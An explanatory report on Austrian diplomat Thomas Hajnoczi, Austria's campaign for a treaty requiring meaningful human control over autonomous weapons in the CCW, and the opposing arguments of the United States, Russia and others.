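# Thomas Hajnoczi, Austria and the dispute with major military powers over new law for autonomous weapons

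## Who was Thomas Hajnoczi, and what was being decided in Geneva?

From 2018 Austria pressed other governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and several other states answered that the existing law of war was enough. The governments debated the question in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons. Thomas Hajnoczi was one of Austria's senior disarmament diplomats in the early years of the dispute.

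### Hajnoczi's career

Hajnoczi (born 1955) joined the Austrian foreign ministry in 1978 and first worked on disarmament. He later served in Budapest, Oslo, New York and Guatemala. He headed the ministry's disarmament department in the 1990s and left in 1999 to become ambassador to Norway. He directed security policy in Vienna from 2003 to 2008, then represented Austria at the Council of Europe. In April 2013 he became ambassador to the UN in Geneva, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to Director-General* (2013).

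According to the European Leadership Network's profile *Thomas Hajnoczi*, he also led Austria's delegations to the talks that produced two disarmament treaties, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. Austria was a vice-chair of the nuclear talks, and *Thomas Hajnoczi, who led establishment of nuclear ban treaty* (Mizukawa, 2020) credits him with a central part in the treaty's adoption. No single state could block either treaty, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. In *Agenda Item 7 a) Universalisation*, a statement to a landmine conference in Oslo, Hajnoczi (2019) recalled that in 1997 even the greatest optimists would not have expected the mine ban to become one of the most widely accepted disarmament treaties.

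Hajnoczi probably became the ministry's Director for Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in late 2017 or early 2018. Alexander Kmentt held that post from 2011 to 2016 and again from 2021, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2025), so Hajnoczi's term falls between those two periods. He was still ambassador in Geneva for most of 2017, and his successor there, Elisabeth Tichy-Fisslberger, arrived only in December of that year, as UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2017) shows. He was certainly director on 20 February 2020, when he was on the programme of a conference in Rio de Janeiro whose papers FUNAG, a foundation of Brazil's foreign ministry, published as *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020).

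Mizukawa reports that Hajnoczi retired from the ministry in October 2020. This is the best available date for the end of his directorship, though he could have handed over the department a little earlier. He seems to have continued in one job after retiring, since the European Leadership Network lists him as chair of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that tries to limit the spread of missiles, from 2020 to 2021. By October 2021, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research centre, was introducing him as the former director in a webinar, which it summarised in *AI on the Battlefield* (2021).

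It is much easier to establish where Hajnoczi worked than what he personally said about autonomous weapons. He followed the subject early. The University of Graz's *Rechtsfragen autonomer Waffensysteme* (2015), the programme of a law seminar that October, lists him for a talk on the state of the Geneva discussions. On 17 October 2018 he co-chaired an event in New York, held alongside the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, with Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The next day, Asaro's *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee* (2018) described the campaign as a coalition of 85 non-governmental organisations in 41 countries. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, quotes Hajnoczi at the event on why states should not wait: "Once they are introduced onto the battlefield, it might be too late."

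Most Austrian statements do not name the speaker. Austria (2019) told a CCW meeting in March of that year that machines should not take decisions over life and death, but the written text identifies only the country. Participant lists show who sat in a delegation, but not who spoke. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) for the CCW's annual meeting that November lists Tichy-Fisslberger as head of the Austrian delegation and does not include Hajnoczi among its members. It is therefore safest to credit words to Hajnoczi only where a record names him, and to credit everything else to Austria.

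### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text sets general terms, and separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons in Protocol III. A law on autonomous weapons could therefore be another protocol. Human Rights Watch (2018) proposed this in April 2018 and thought states could complete it by the end of 2019. Such a protocol would be a legally binding instrument, so the states that joined it would be obliged to follow it.

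About 127 states belonged to the convention by late 2024, and speakers at a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed conference, counted the large military powers' membership among its strengths (IGF, *The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2024). The CCW works by consensus, so those powers, like any other member, could also block a decision by objecting.

A group of experts met during the year and wrote a report with recommendations, which every participating member state had to accept. The report then went to the annual meeting of member states, usually in November, which set the next year's work, also by consensus. A single state that opposed a treaty could therefore block progress at either stage. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned of this in 2018, when Austria and others proposed opening negotiations the following year. At the VCDNP webinar, after he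 had retired, Hajnoczi called the Geneva group's progress important but limited, since consensus allows only the lowest common denominator.

There is a serious argument for requiring consensus. Rules on autonomous weapons will do little if the states most able to build such weapons don't accept them, and requiring consensus at least keeps those states in the negotiations. But it also allows a reluctant state to negotiate indefinitely without agreeing to anything.

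The subject came to the CCW from the UN Human Rights Council, where it was first raised in 2013. CCW states began informal meetings on it in May 2014 and continued them for three years. In 2016 they created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group was open to any CCW member, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups could attend. Eighty-four countries took part in the April 2018 session (Wareham, *Report on Activities*, 2018).

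The GGE's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that states kept this wording broad on purpose because, after three years of talks, they still disagreed about what the problem was, let alone how to solve it. The group had a mandate to discuss the issue, but drafting an agreement would take a separate formal decision, called a negotiating mandate. The practical question in Geneva each November was whether to take that step, and any treaty text would still be a long way off if they did.

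### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that states at the GGE's 2019 meetings generally accepted that the discussion should focus on two "critical functions": selecting a target and applying force to it. A drone that flies itself but leaves both functions to a remote pilot is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. States also accepted that autonomy is a matter of degree, with no obvious line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

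Some existing weapons can already select and engage targets by themselves. At the VCDNP webinar, Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, gave the example of a navy frigate's combat direction system, which can do so for short periods. Sauer thought such a system could still count as being under meaningful human control, the standard Austria wanted to write into law. This standard means that a person understands an attack, and can influence it, well enough to judge it and answer for it. The frigate's crew can foresee what the system will do because it runs briefly and in uncluttered surroundings. But Sauer thought a human would have to control every step if the weapon were a gun turret on a robotic tank in a city.

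It is hard to regulate these weapons by technical definition, because the frigate's system and the turret might perform identical functions. They differ in where they operate, for how long, and how much else is nearby.

Sauer also explained why militaries want autonomous weapons. They can keep operating when the enemy jams the radio link that a remotely operated weapon depends on. They also react faster, because there is no delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response. Sauer considered this speed the main reason for developing weapons that leave humans out of targeting altogether.

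### The law already in force

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars are fought, including which weapons and attacks are lawful. Three of its rules came up constantly in Geneva.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. The attacker must check the target, choose a method and time that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

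Some of these rules are harder to automate than others. A sensor may be good at recognising a tank, but proportionality requires someone to weigh expected civilian deaths against the value of the target that day, and the two have no common unit. Precaution is difficult because an attack that was lawful at launch may become unlawful before it lands. Hajnoczi argued at the webinar that complying with all three rules takes human judgement in context because circumstances on a battlefield can change so fast.

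Laura Bruun of the Stockholm institute, who spoke on the same panel, pointed to a disagreement underlying this one. IHL binds people, not machines, but how much a person may hand over to a machine depends on whether one reads the law as governing only effects or also how people reach their decisions. If only effects matter, a weapon that reliably hits lawful targets and keeps civilian harm within legal limits complies, however little the commander was involved. If the decision process matters too, a human must also have made the judgments. Bruun thought the law needed further clarification on what it requires from humans and what it permits machines to do.

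IHL also applies before any battle. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must conduct a weapon review to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer might conclude, for instance, that a ship's defensive system is lawful on the open sea but not beside a busy harbour, and the navy would then write that limit into its orders.

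Many states in the GGE saw these reviews as a good way to keep autonomous weapons within the law. But each state reviews weapons at its own discretion, so one government may approve a weapon that another would reject. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, also told the GGE in 2019 that functions built on machine learning can be hard to review at all, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin. The European Union and the Netherlands wanted states to be more open about their reviews and to share good practice, which would help reduce the inconsistency but would not make machine learning easier to review.

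### Three questions that the debate ran together

The debate in Geneva involved three questions: whether IHL applies to autonomous weapons, whether it is sufficient for them, and whether states should negotiate a treaty now. Speakers often treated these as a single choice between existing law and new law.

States never seriously disputed that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The GGE affirmed this by consensus in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), and CCW states endorsed the same sentence in November 2019 as the first of their eleven guiding principles. States disagreed over whether IHL is sufficient, and in particular whether it is clear enough about weapons that choose their own targets.

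A government's view on whether existing IHL was sufficient did not determine its view on a treaty. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, a joint statement of commitments without legal force. Russia objected to the timing, calling the whole issue "extremely premature and speculative" in October 2018, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *UN head calls for a ban*. Brazil wanted both full compliance with existing IHL and a new protocol, and saw no tension between them. The GGE noted in 2018 that the options before it were not necessarily mutually exclusive.

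The same report records an example of the confusion, an unattributed view that as IHL is fully applicable to these weapons, "no further legal measures were needed". Everyone agreed that IHL applied, but this conclusion does not follow, because a law can apply fully to a weapon and still be too vague to settle what a commander may do with it. Nor would a real gap in IHL by itself show that a treaty was the best way to fill it, or that the CCW was the place to write one. Under the consensus rule, however, Austria had to persuade every other member state both that existing law was insufficient and that it was time to negotiate, while a state opposed to a treaty could prevent negotiations from starting with a single objection on either ground.

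## Why did Austria say autonomous weapons needed a new treaty?

Austria agreed with the other governments that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. But it objected that IHL does not specify how much control a person must keep over an attack, so without a new rule each government would decide for itself.

### From human judgement to a new rule

Austria gave the fullest early version of this argument at the March 2019 GGE meeting. Kayser and Beck (2019) quote it at length in *Convergence?*, a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

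Austria began with the three rules that govern attacks. It said that proportionality "requires a distinctively human judgement" and that weighing civilian harm correctly could be impossible in a populated area where the situation changes rapidly. Precaution required that people be able to override the weapon. Austria was less definite about distinction because it could not tell how good the technology would become, but it doubted that the data would be good enough.

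In a second statement at the same meeting, Austria said that accurate data is scarce during fighting because conditions keep changing, communications fail and the warring parties hold back what they know. A system built on inaccurate data could choose its targets badly, and if it kept learning, it could multiply its early mistakes. Austria therefore rejected any weapon that changes its own target profiles, the descriptions it uses to recognise a target.

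Austria then argued that IHL addresses people, so legal obligations and accountability "can by definition not be outsourced to machines". The United Nations report on the GGE's 2018 session, adopted by consensus, already contained the same point about accountability.

According to the chair's summary of the 2018 talks, international humanitarian law does not expressly mention human control, though one can derive the idea from the duty to comply with the law. Estonia told the March 2019 meeting that control is simply a practical means of complying and does not come from any separate legal rule. On this view, a commander needs whatever control makes the attack lawful, and the amount varies with the weapon and the surroundings.

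Austria also thought that the amount of human control required varied, but it did not trust governments to arrive at the same minimum by themselves. It said a weapon review "does not give a clear legal standard" because each state only asks whether its own reading of international law permits the weapon. If two governments reviewed the same attack drone, one might insist that an operator approve every target, while the other might be satisfied if a commander chose the area and the hours of operation. The text of IHL does not specify which of them is right. Austria concluded that states urgently needed to settle the minimum acceptable human control, and that "a specific international legal norm is thus needed".

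The argument depends mostly on this last step, and the obvious objection is that IHL is already full of vague standards, such as "excessive" harm, which armies apply to new weapons without a treaty for each one. Later remarks by Austria (2025) at UN consultations in New York suggest an answer. States wrote IHL for humans, and with an autonomous weapon, people make many of the key decisions long before it reaches the battlefield. A soldier can apply a vague standard to the scene in front of them, but a developer has to turn it into software before anyone has seen the scene. Austria also reported that GGE members had turned out to mean significantly different things by "control" and "predictability", which is some evidence that they would not converge without a written rule.

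Austria also discussed criminal liability in New York. A conviction usually requires proof that the accused knew of or intended the crime. If an autonomous weapon hits an ambulance that its commander neither saw nor expected, a prosecutor may find nobody who meets that test. Austria feared that some actors might use the weapons deliberately to spread responsibility so widely that nobody could be punished. Belgium, by contrast, said in 2019 that the commander always remains responsible and that there should never be an accountability gap. But a commander who is responsible in principle may still not be convicted, and Austria wanted rules to ensure that whoever authorised an attack could predict and explain its effects.

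### Hajnoczi's own remarks

On 27 August 2018, Hajnoczi told the GGE that human control "is a must if we want to stay within established legal and ethical frameworks", according to *A simple premise* (Acheson, 2018), written for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will. He added that both law and morality forbid giving machines the authority to kill.

An opponent could use that remark to argue that a treaty is unnecessary because the law already forbids the delegation. Austria's position makes sense only if IHL requires human control but does not define what counts as enough.

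In October 2018 Hajnoczi gave *The New York Times* a moral reason. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quotes him as saying that a machine "doesn't have any measure of moral judgment or mercy". This objection would still apply if better sensors let a weapon kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. It also goes further than international humanitarian law, which does not generally require soldiers to spare enemy fighters who have not surrendered and are not out of action. Anyone who accepts this argument therefore has a reason to want new law even if existing law is perfectly clear.

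Austria connected the moral argument to the law through the Martens Clause, which appears in the CCW's preamble. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons are such a case and that they violate both humanity and public conscience. Its evidence about public conscience included the support of many governments for human control. That shows broad support for the principle, but the same governments disagreed about what control involves and whether to write a treaty, so the clause cannot settle those questions.

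Hajnoczi's longest recorded argument for a treaty is in the VCDNP's summary of its October 2021 webinar, held a year after he retired. Besides discussing human judgement in applying IHL and the limits of consensus, he raised the "black box" problem, meaning that people cannot predict what an AI system will do. In 2019, Austria had used the same phrase for systems whose choices people cannot explain. Before launching an attack, a commander needs to be able to predict what the system will do, and an investigator needs to be able to explain its choices afterwards.

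He also argued that responsibility and accountability are intrinsically human, so nobody can delegate them to a machine. He wanted legal norms without delay and closed by saying that not everything that becomes technically possible should be allowed.

### From a call for a ban to a negotiating mandate

Austria had only asked for discussion when the subject first came up in 2013. On 9 April 2018, it told the GGE that it supported a legally binding ban (Human Rights Watch, 2018). Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined the campaign's list of countries calling for a ban that week, bringing the total from 22 to 26. China later explained that it wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development or production. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) describes Austria's call as covering autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control.

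In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted a joint working paper asking the CCW for a mandate to draft a binding treaty that would "ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions" of these weapons, as quoted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The paper's title refers to legal, humanitarian and ethical concerns, so the three governments did not mean to confine the negotiations to compliance with IHL. The GGE's report mentioned the proposal but omitted the word "meaningful", describing its aim as "human control".

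The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page dates the paper to 8 April 2018, which is almost certainly wrong. It gives that date to every 2018 working paper it lists, including those numbered for the second session. The GGE's report and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* both list the paper among the documents for 27–31 August.

The proposal left negotiators to define "meaningful". Austria defended this in March 2019 by saying that "only in negotiations we will be able to clarify the open points". A cautious government might be reluctant to start drafting before it knows what the central term covers. But a state can take part in negotiations without having to join the resulting treaty, and five years of discussion had not produced a definition.

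The proposal did not win consensus, but Austria kept pressing for it. In October 2018 it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that states had to act "before diplomacy is overtaken by facts". In September 2019 Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg called in the General Assembly for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, saying that "we cannot allow machines to decide over human life and death".

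### Why a duty of control works as a ban

The ban Schallenberg spoke of is close in practice to the human control that the joint proposal sought to ensure. If the law requires meaningful human control over every attack, nobody can lawfully use a weapon that makes such control impossible. Human Rights Watch called the requirement "effectively the same as a prohibition on weapons that lack such control", and Brazil told the UN in October 2018 that the joint proposal would outlaw such weapons.

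A duty to control attacks would bar a state from using weapons it cannot control, but not from building or stockpiling them. China's narrower ban would also have allowed states to build and stockpile such weapons. Human Rights Watch therefore wanted the treaty to prohibit development and production as well as use.

A duty of control would also leave many uses of autonomous systems lawful. The frigate defence system in Frank Sauer's example could stay in service, though using the same software in a city might break the rule. This is an advantage over a ban on "autonomous weapons" as such, which would first need an agreed definition and could prohibit systems that navies have used for years.

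Austria drew the line less carefully in March 2019, when it said that states must not develop weapons whose very design conflicts with international law, and that "weapons with autonomy in critical functions are a case in point". Read literally, that description would include the frigate.

### The more exact position of 2024

In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria proposed prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It would prohibit those whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. It would also prohibit those that select and attack people in a way that violates human dignity, the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. States could keep all other autonomous weapons, but only under rules that ensure meaningful human control.

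The submission sets out several conditions for that control. The users must understand how the weapon functions and assess the setting in which they will use it. They must then set any limits these steps call for on the weapon's operating time, area, number of attacks and types of target. For a ship defending itself against drones, this might mean that the crew knows what sensor readings trigger the guns, checks for civilian aircraft, and switches the system on for twenty minutes against fast objects heading for the ship. The operator must also be able to judge whether the foreseeable effects are legally and morally acceptable.

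Austria added in New York that the rules must prevent states from evading them through "nominal human input". Its concern was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without examining it. An operator who approves targets as fast as they appear on a screen is formally in charge, but lacks the understanding that the 2024 conditions require.

Austria holds that weapons with unpredictable or uncontrollable effects would already violate IHL, so its opponents can say that the first prohibition adds nothing. The best reply is that with an express rule, each government would not have to reach that conclusion in its own weapon review. The second prohibition is harder to interpret. In 2019 Austria said that it could not accept a system that might choose to attack humans, which sounds like a ban on all autonomous weapons aimed at people. The 2024 text prohibits them only if they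 select people "in a manner that violates" dignity and the other principles, and leaves unclear whether any manner of doing so would be acceptable. In 2025 Austria was still asking states to work out the rules for weapons aimed at people in more detail.

The division into prohibited and regulated weapons had wide support by then. In April 2024, Austria hosted a conference in Vienna with delegates from 144 states, and Schallenberg's closing summary reported a "strong convergence" on this division, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador in Geneva, presented the draft text before the GGE in similar terms. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) called it a translation of IHL principles "written for humans" into autonomous warfare.

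### Earlier weapons treaties

States have often written special rules for weapons to which IHL already applied. Austria said in 2025 that many disarmament treaties specify what IHL means for a particular technology, as the CCW itself does. This is a good answer to the claim that IHL needs no supplement because it already applies fully to autonomous weapons. It does not show that autonomous weapons would be as easy to regulate as earlier weapons.

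Chile, China and Costa Rica all cited the ban on blinding lasers. CCW members agreed on it in 1995, before armies had begun to use the weapons widely, and the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom all joined. It is the closest precedent for acting early by consensus. But the ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the major powers gave up little by accepting it. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, and it offers the speed that militaries want.

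Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, show what can happen when consensus fails. In October 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the CCW to set up a group to "negotiate a legally-binding instrument that addresses the humanitarian concerns" posed by these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* reprints the text and lists 20 more states that formally supported it, including Germany, Italy and Chile. The title of the 2018 paper on autonomous weapons repeats this wording almost exactly.

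The CCW did not adopt that mandate. Norway then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, Austria hosted one of the conferences in Vienna in 2007, and states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. The process took about a year and a half. The United Kingdom joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The 1997 mine ban had come about in much the same way. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was negotiated at the UN, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

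Human Rights Watch (2021) recommended the same course for autonomous weapons if the CCW again refused a mandate. Negotiations can also start under the CCW without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a negotiating conference in writing, and the conference goes ahead if a majority of members, currently at least 65, agree (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Hajnoczi's complaint about consensus therefore applies to the GGE and the annual meetings, but not to every route to a protocol. A majority still cannot make the reluctant powers attend such a conference or join any protocol it produces.

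### Would a treaty matter without the major powers?

In its 2020 survey, Human Rights Watch named China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as the countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons. A treaty that none of them joined would mostly bind states without autonomous weapons programmes.

Supporters reply that a treaty can still set a norm. *Code and Conflict*, from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, argues that legal rules would reduce risks and better protect civilians even if some states stayed out. Liechtenstein told the UN in 2018 that the resistance of "very few States" should not keep the large majority from having new standards, and that it had not done so on other disarmament questions. Kmentt's more specific reason is that autonomous weapons will be relatively cheap and will spread easily, so the states that matter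 will include many buyers as well as the few big developers.

The earlier treaties give this reply mixed support. The mine ban and the cluster munitions convention led most governments to reject weapons that many armies had treated as ordinary. But the United States, bound by neither, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in 2025, and five European states bordering Russia or its ally Belarus decided that year to leave the mine ban. A norm against uncontrolled autonomous weapons might be weaker still, because breaches would be harder to detect. Investigators can identify a cluster munition from an unexploded bomblet, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's wreck whether a person or a program chose the target.

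However, states with significant militaries have joined Austria's coalition since 2018. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to "move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*. Three were observer states, and Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists the other 39, all CCW members. They include Austria, Pakistan, Italy, France and Germany, the last two of which had preferred a political declaration in 2018. But the 42 states offered to negotiate inside the CCW, and did not commit to a treaty that the United States and Russia refused to join.

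## Why did the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom say existing law was enough?

The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed the treaty Austria wanted, but they started from different premises. The United States pointed to autonomous functions that armies had used for decades. Russia and the United Kingdom said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, and the United Kingdom added that it did not intend to develop any.

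### The United States: duties fall on people

The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a working paper for the GGE, describes the law of war as a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. A later paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), calls IHL "comprehensive".

The American case begins with a point that Austria also accepted, that IHL imposes duties on people. The person who fires a homing missile, not the missile itself, has to determine whether the target is a military objective. An autonomous weapon therefore does not need to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, so long as people can use it lawfully. This is a good answer to the claim that the weapons are illegal because machines cannot make legal judgements, but a weaker answer to Austria's doubt that people could fulfil their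 duties when the weapon picks its target later.

The 2019 paper addresses that problem by distinguishing three ways of using autonomous functions. In its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States turned this distinction into draft conclusions for the GGE.

Sometimes an operator has already chosen the target and the weapon only has to find it. A missile fired at an air-defence system might compare the signals it detects with an onboard library and steer towards the match. In other cases the machine only provides information. A radar can calculate where incoming shells came from, and a person then decides whether to fire back. According to the United States, how far that person may rely on the machine's assessment depends on how often it misidentifies civilian objects as military ones, the other evidence and how urgent the decision is.

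The contested use is a commander activating a weapon that will attack targets the commander does not yet know of. The United States gave the examples of a system that shoots down incoming rockets and a field of anti-tank mines laid across a mountain pass with no particular tank in mind. It concluded that a commander can respect the principle of distinction by intending to hit a certain kind of military target and using a weapon that reliably selects that kind.

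The 2020 commentary also lists what the commander must consider when judging proportionality, including the civilians likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, the weapon's performance, the danger to civilians when it strikes, and the number of military targets it is likely to meet. The commander must also take feasible precautions, such as issuing warnings, monitoring the weapon or using ammunition that destroys itself.

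The comparison with mines shows that IHL can govern a weapon whose user doesn't know what it will hit. But states added a CCW protocol with detailed restrictions on mines rather than rely on the general rules alone, so the example also gives Austria some support.

The United States called existing law "comprehensive", but it still wanted states to agree on how to read the rules. In September 2020 it told the GGE that "much more work can be done on IHL" (*An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies*, 2020). Its draft conclusions were a serious attempt to help states reach agreement. This could reduce the differences between governments that worried Austria, although any government could still keep its own reading.

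### Judgement or control

In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States explained that it disliked the phrase "human control" because the aim should be for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A 2012 Pentagon directive accordingly requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies. For example, a ship's Phalanx gun can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be better there.

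An operator can also control a weapon while exercising hardly any judgement, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve every strike. Conversely, a machine can do what a person would want while that person has no control. The US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground, as the pilot would have wanted, and then hands it back. The paper concludes that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

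Austria had the same worry about the operator who presses the button, and the two governments were closer on this point than their wording suggests. The United States complained that people interpret "human control" in different ways, but its own term, "appropriate", is at least as vague. In *Expert meeting lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross reads the same rules of IHL as requiring a minimum level of human control, and derives from them a need for predictability, human supervision and limits on how forces use the weapon. This disagreement about what IHL already requires supports Austria's case for a specific rule.

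The American objection to a single level of control is stronger. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group of scholars who work on robot arms control, found that any single formula for proper control tends to be either too loose or too strict. They thought the Dutch approach, which counts control exercised while planning an attack, was too loose. A treaty that demanded human approval of every shot would be too strict, because it would disable a ship's missile defences. But a treaty could instead require commanders to set limits suited to the weapon and the surroundings, as Austria later proposed.

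The United States also argued that rapid technical change would soon make any new standard obsolete. This would be true of a rule about a particular sensor or algorithm, but the argument is much less convincing for general rules, because the Pentagon was still relying on its 2012 directive in 2020.

### Weapon reviews and accidents

The United States relied on testing, training and weapon reviews to put IHL into practice. Under Pentagon policy, lawyers examine certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. The 2017 paper says that reviewers generally consider whether the law forbids the weapon in all circumstances, and that most questions about targeting can only be answered with the facts of a particular operation.

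Although this kind of legal review can reject a weapon that nobody could ever use lawfully, it cannot settle much of Austria's question, including how long a lawful weapon may search for targets and over what area.

States also carry out their own reviews and seldom publish them. The United States supports sharing good practice where secrecy and commercial restrictions allow. It is not a party to the protocol that makes reviews compulsory and does not regard Article 36 as customary law, so it treats its own reviews as good practice. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by Article 36, a British non-profit named after the review rule, considers how states could strengthen reviews to check for meaningful human control. In published evidence to a House of Lords committee, a speaker said it was unclear whether any proven methods existed for testing some AI weapons effectively.

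The United States said in its papers that commanders and operators are responsible for their decisions whatever weapon they use. But it also said that an accident or malfunction does not violate IHL, even if it kills civilians, and that investigators must judge a commander on the information available at the time. Both principles already apply to ordinary weapons, but they mean that a careful commander may have broken no law when a well-tested weapon fails, which is close to the outcome Austria feared.

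### Can autonomy protect civilians?

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists five ways in which autonomy could reduce civilian harm:

- Munitions can destroy or disarm themselves, as some anti-aircraft rounds do so that missed shots are less dangerous when they fall.
- AI can search hours of surveillance video and make commanders more aware of civilians nearby.
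- Software can estimate the damage from an attack in minutes, where planners once took hours or days.
- Automatic targeting can make weapons more accurate, so that forces need fewer or smaller warheads.
- Robots that scout ahead, and defences that shoot down rockets, can give soldiers time to avoid firing back hastily.

To illustrate the accuracy of guided weapons, the paper cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft attacked it in hundreds of sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

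Those bombs were more accurate, but they did not select their targets, which people had marked with a laser. Much of the list has the same weakness, since nobody needs an autonomous weapon to search video or estimate damage. The paper also gives two more relevant examples, a defence system that fires at incoming rockets and mortar shells and the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, which releases submunitions that search for tanks and armoured vehicles. These are good reasons not to ban every weapon that selects targets, but they are weaker arguments against a human-control requirement that would let armies keep such systems under suitable limits.

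The paper also does not compare civilian deaths with and without weapons that select their own targets. Greater precision may also lead to more attacks. The United States pointed out in 2017 that "smart" weapons allow attacks in places where cruder ones would cause excessive civilian casualties. Total civilian harm could therefore rise even if each attack did less.

### Russia: complete law and missing weapons

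In its 2019 working paper *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Russia said that the restrictions in international humanitarian law fully cover highly automated weapons and "do not need to be modernized or adapted". It cited the rules against indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, the duty to take precautions, and the operation planner's role in deciding whether and how to use the weapon.

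Russia also thought there was nothing yet to regulate. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", since no such weapons were in operation and states had no common definition. Russia first wanted to settle on a definition that allowed for future technology and was acceptable to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists.

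The United States took nearly the opposite view of definitions. Evans (2018) reports in *Too Early for a Ban* that the United States considered a specific definition unnecessary and thought negotiating one would take time away from understanding the issues. But it agreed with Russia that treaty negotiations were premature.

Russia's claim that autonomous weapons did not exist depended heavily on how it defined them. Its 2019 definition covers only unmanned systems "other than ordnance" (munitions) that work without any operator involvement, and Russia excluded drones as well. In 2018 it had objected to defining the weapons by their critical functions because that would include highly automated systems already in service. So weapons that select and attack targets did exist, and Russia wanted to keep them out of the discussion.

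Governments can keep fielding new systems while they wait for a definition, and by Russia's reasoning each of these could then count as an existing system that states should leave alone. The argument that a treaty was premature because the weapons were imaginary therefore fails. A narrower argument for waiting still holds, because states that cannot agree on what they want to restrict may find it hard to draft a restriction.

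In a March 2019 paper, Russia called human control an important limit and said that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and switch the weapon off. But it rejected an international standard and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. It also warned against dividing weapons into "bad" and "good" ones according to political preferences. Russia's position is easy to misread because in November 2019, according to Human Rights Watch, it dismissed "human control" as a subjective idea that was irrelevant to the discussion.

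Russia's objection that a standard would be subjective is weak on its own, because Russia accepts the rule of proportionality, which also depends on judgement. It has a stronger political objection, that governments could use a vague standard to accuse their rivals while excusing themselves. A treaty would need fairly concrete duties to prevent this.

Like the United States, Russia expected autonomy to make attacks more accurate. It also expected machines to reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, mental state and "ethical, religious or moral stance". A machine has no hatred that might lead it to commit a massacre, but it also lacks the conscience that might lead a soldier to refuse an order. Hajnoczi's moral objection was close to this second point.

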